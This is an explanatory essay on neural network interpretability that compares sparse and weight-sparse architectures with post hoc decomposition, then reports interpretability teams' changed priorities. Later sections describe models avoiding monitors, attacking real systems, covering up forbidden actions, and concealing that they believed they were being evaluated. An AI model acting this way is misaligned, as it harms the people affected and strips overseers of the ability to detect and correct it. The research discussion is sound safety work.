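Two neurons that can be active together do better by mixing features. If one fires on A and B and the other on A and C, each feature produces a different pattern. Allowing only one active neuron at a time removes this advantage. With three neurons, clean ones, which each fire on a single feature, do as well as any others. Unequal frequencies can also favor clean neurons. If A is present in 70% of inputs and each of the others in 10%, a single neuron has a lower loss if it fires on A alone (0.33) than if it fires on A or B (0.44).

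Real text has far more than four features, and many are rare, so a layer of any practical width will probably leave some without their own neuron. The argument is therefore still evidence against a language model in which *every* neuron has a single role, but it is much weaker evidence on whether most neurons could.

Recent results suggest that most can, at least in easy settings. The Sparse Transformer's neurons were much easier to describe than a dense model's. Korznikov and colleagues closely examined 20 random neurons and found a recognizable concept for each, such as planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story. But children's stories contain relatively few concepts for 8,192 neurons per layer to represent.

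Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Engineers had made these improvements to help deep layers learn, without interpretability in mind. The 2023 argument is therefore a weaker reason to give up on architectural changes than it seemed at the time.

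### Making the weights sparse

In the Sparse Transformer, few neurons are active at a time, but each one can still connect to every coordinate of the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, limits the connections instead. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many. The researchers also mildly limit activity, leaving a quarter of the units active at each point.

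The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few units as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed all other units at their average activations.

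At any given loss, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from a dense model that predicted code about as well. Removing only a circuit's units from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task. The circuits were therefore necessary as well as sufficient, which is stronger evidence than sufficiency alone.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, so most of those connections play no part in this task.

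A second circuit led to a testable prediction. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, while a flat list with one has 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues found this failure in the full model and in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting mistakes on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit is better evidence of understanding than a diagram.

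The diagram for this circuit is less complete than the one for quotation marks. The circuit's six main units have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the diagram omits another 59 units with 1,217 connections. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. More generally, they found that complex tasks still involved concepts spread over several units, each of which also did other things.

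*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea to single weights. It tested a weight-sparse model of code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. The zeros need no explanation, so together with the explained weights they make up much of the models' parameters. Understanding a whole model would still require working out how the weights act together.

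The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Most of Gao and colleagues' models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both its performance and its interpretability. But the researchers haven't managed to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

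### Bridges to an existing model

Since weight-sparse models are unlikely to replace ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an ordinary model. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two before every attention and MLP layer with a pair of maps called a bridge. If $h^{\text{d}}$ and $h^{\text{s}}$ are the residual vectors at the same depth in the dense and sparse models, an encoder $f$ and a decoder $g$ learn to translate between them:

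$$f(h^{\text{d}}) \approx h^{\text{s}}, \qquad g(h^{\text{s}}) \approx h^{\text{d}}.$$

Training also uses hybrids, which run the early layers of one model, pass the activations through a bridge, and run the remaining layers of the other. These hybrids are trained to match the dense model's output. Ideally the two models would be interchangeable at every layer, but training on every combination would take a lot of compute, so training covers only hybrids that switch models once.

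To test the bridges, the researchers took a prompt with a double-quoted string and found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They set the channel to its value for a single quotation mark, then translated this change through a bridge and applied it to a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line ending in "return True" like one ending in "while True", which should be followed by a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

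These results show that the dense model has directions that correspond to the chosen channels and affect its answers, but not that it computes those answers with the sparse model's circuit. A sparse model could match the dense one at each bridge and still compute differently between bridges, much as a transcoder can. Gao and colleagues chose the channels by hand and call the work preliminary.

Bridges are one of several compromises between the two approaches. Tamkin and colleagues add codebooks to a pretrained model and fine-tune it, although their experiments with frozen weights suggest that the original model doesn't already use discrete codes. Shabalin and Piotrowski change much less, since they keep a model's strongest neurons and train only a matrix to correct the layer's output. Their results apply more directly to the original model, but some of the neurons they keep may be polysemantic.

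### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Developers would have more reason to adopt an interpretable architecture if it also made training cheaper. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reports one that does, at least at small scale. It takes the idea behind mixture-of-experts models to an extreme by shrinking each expert to a single neuron, with no activation function. For an input $z$, the layer computes

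$$\text{output}(z) = \sum_{i \in S(z)} g_i(z)\; w_i^{\text{out}}\,(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot z).$$

A gating network picks the set $S(z)$ of eight neurons and gives each a weight $g_i$. The full layer sums several such groups. Each neuron is a rank-one matrix $w_i^{\text{out}} w_i^{\text{in}\,T}$, the same form as the pieces in parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues look for these pieces in the weights of an already trained network, whereas Schug trains the network with them from the start.

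Computing a separate score for every neuron would be slow, so the gating network computes two short lists of scores, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list. Two lists of 1,000 scores are enough to choose among a million neurons. In the largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the parameters in these layers.

Schug trained models with up to 4 billion parameters at four fixed compute budgets, and compared the new layers with two kinds of dense layer and two kinds of mixture-of-experts layer. Schug measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better, and reports that replacing all of a transformer's MLP layers with the new layers lowered perplexity across the budgets. Leaving out the activation function was important. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 18.19 without one and between 20.64 and 21.09 with the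 three activation functions Schug tried.

However, the compute budgets were small. The largest was 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which a single H100 GPU can do in hours. Many architectures look good at this scale but lose their advantage at larger ones, so the result is a reason to try larger models but not yet to expect the same advantage from them.

The interpretability results come from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on children's stories. Once the gating network has chosen its neurons, the layer applies an ordinary matrix to its input, which is easier to analyze than a nonlinear function. Schug treats each choice of neurons as a circuit and compares circuits by their gating weights. Circuits for names formed one cluster near those for pronouns, and circuits for punctuation marks formed others. In the second-to-last layer, the circuits most similar to the one for "dog" included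 those for other animals. The circuits nearest to the one for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. Altering the circuits showed that they are involved in recalling facts.

This is evidence that *groups* of neurons have recognizable roles, but single neurons might not. A linear neuron's output also changes sign when its input does, so the neuron could have one role for positive inputs and an unrelated one for negative inputs, as some of Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces did. The linear circuit explains what the layer did after the gating network selected the neurons, but not how it selected them. Attribution graphs have a similar gap when researchers treat attention patterns as fixed.

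### Where the error goes

Both approaches usually have drawbacks. Post hoc decomposition leaves the original model's performance unchanged, but the explanation only approximates the model. Built-in interpretability avoids this approximation because the units are the network's own, but the network may perform worse or need more resources. The table compares the drawbacks researchers have reported.

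| Approach | Network explained | Reported cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-style dictionary | The original | When inserted, loss rises to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute | GPT-4 |
| Parameter decomposition (VPD) | The original | With only the important pieces, loss rises to its level 12% of the way through training | 67 million parameters |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | A fine-tuned version | Performs about as well as a model less than half its size | 410 million parameters |
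| Softmax linear units | A new network | Almost none | About 50 billion parameters |
| Parity bottleneck layers | A new network | 8–14 times the training compute | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Weight-sparse transformers | A new network | 100–1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
| Sparsely gated linear neurons | A new network | None at small budgets | 4 billion parameters (four layers for interpretability) |

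A tenfold compute penalty has different consequences in different rows of the table. Inserting a dictionary into GPT-4 is an experiment, and nobody has to use the degraded copy. A developer training a bottleneck model to parity has to use the extra compute or give users a weaker model.

The error of a post hoc method is also easy to underestimate. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit can require SAEs in several layers, which could make the damage worse. He suspected that many people hadn't noticed because papers reported the change in loss on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction takes far more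 compute than the last.

Methods have improved since these 2024 figures, but a small gap in loss can still account for most of the difference between a capable model and a mediocre one. An explanation that misses this difference may cover grammar and common phrases but leave out the abilities that people most want to understand.

The two built-in methods with the least overhead in the table also have the weakest evidence of interpretability. The interpretability gain from softmax linear units was uncertain in the largest model, and the only evidence for the linear neurons is a small case study. Weight-sparse transformers have the most detailed circuits and by far the highest overhead. No built-in method has yet combined strong evidence of interpretability with low overhead in a large language model.

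### What can stay hidden

The gaps in a post hoc explanation are usually visible, for example as error nodes in an attribution graph. Some are harder to see, such as when a transcoder is accurate on its training data but works differently from the layer.

Built-in methods have a different weakness, which is that training under the constraint can move information to wherever the constraint doesn't apply. For example, the LayerNorm after a softmax linear unit restored features that the activation function had suppressed. In the codebook model with discrete attention heads, the MLP layers remained continuous. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit stores nesting depth in the size of an activation, so knowing which units are active isn't enough to understand the circuit.

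A post hoc method freezes the network, so the network can't adapt in this way. That is an advantage for anyone worried that a model might learn to avoid a monitor, provided that developers don't later train the model against the explanation. Only the explanation is trained, and the risk is that it learns something the network doesn't compute.

Hidden structure is therefore a problem for both approaches. With either one, researchers need to test a claim about a unit in the full network, on inputs they didn't use to find it. The prediction about long nested lists is a good example. An explanation based on transcoders could pass the same kind of test, and the test is still necessary when the architecture is sparse.

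### Who can use each approach

Anyone with access to a model's weights can apply a post hoc method. If the weights are secret, only the developer and people the developer trusts can do so. Reading neurons directly takes almost no setup, and Tigges and colleagues have published an online atlas of neurons, so some of the work needs doing only once. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that attribution graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than transcoder graphs, though the neuron graphs were still useful for studying circuits.

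Built-in methods depend even more on developers, because someone has to choose them before training starts. A company has little reason to accept a hundredfold increase in cost, or even a tenfold one, when its competitors don't. Regulation could change this. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. No such model exists yet for the hardest tasks that language models do, so the rule would have no effect there. She also makes a weaker proposal, which would require organizations that sell black boxes to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. This would at least show how large the performance gap is.

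Built-in interpretability seems most likely to spread as a side effect of changes that developers want anyway. Improvements made for other reasons made Cammarata's image models easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models already make MLP layers 8 to 64 times as wide without a matching increase in compute, and sparse layers need that kind of width. But width and sparsity don't guarantee readable units, because readability also depends on how the model selects units and what else it can use to carry information.

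### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from the goal that motivated much of its dictionary learning work, which was to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction.

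One reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that models have already misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

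Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text looks more tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

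This post hoc method produces a description in ordinary text. It doesn't decompose anything, since no part of the description corresponds to a particular neuron or weight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools like this in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

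Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Its December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability as two of six research orientations with different goals. It also includes built-in methods in its survey of ways to extract features.

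The new priorities change what counts as success for post hoc decomposition. A transcoder that explains only part of a model can still be worth using if it helps investigators find the cause of a particular failure and confirm it by intervening. They have to weigh it against alternatives that may give a useful answer sooner, including probes, text descriptions and the network's own neurons. Completeness still matters for showing that a model has *no* dangerous mechanism, because a partial explanation can't rule out one in the part it misses.

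A horizon of 6 to 18 months is a serious obstacle for built-in interpretability, because a new architecture can't help investigate a model that has already misbehaved, and developing one to the level of current models would probably take longer. But if models do more of their reasoning internally, an architecture that kept it readable would become more valuable. The update is a decision about priorities and doesn't show that either approach has failed.

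Other researchers still think a much fuller account is possible. Cammarata argues that the outlook is far better than he had feared, because people can study networks without untangling them first. But a complete account can still be long even when its units are readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

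Gao and colleagues suggest a compromise that would suit the shorter horizon. Researchers could train a sparse model with bridges on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, instead of trying to explain everything a large model does. This would take less compute than covering all of the model's training data, and it would explain a model that people already use. Gao and colleagues have so far tested bridges only on small models trained on Python code.
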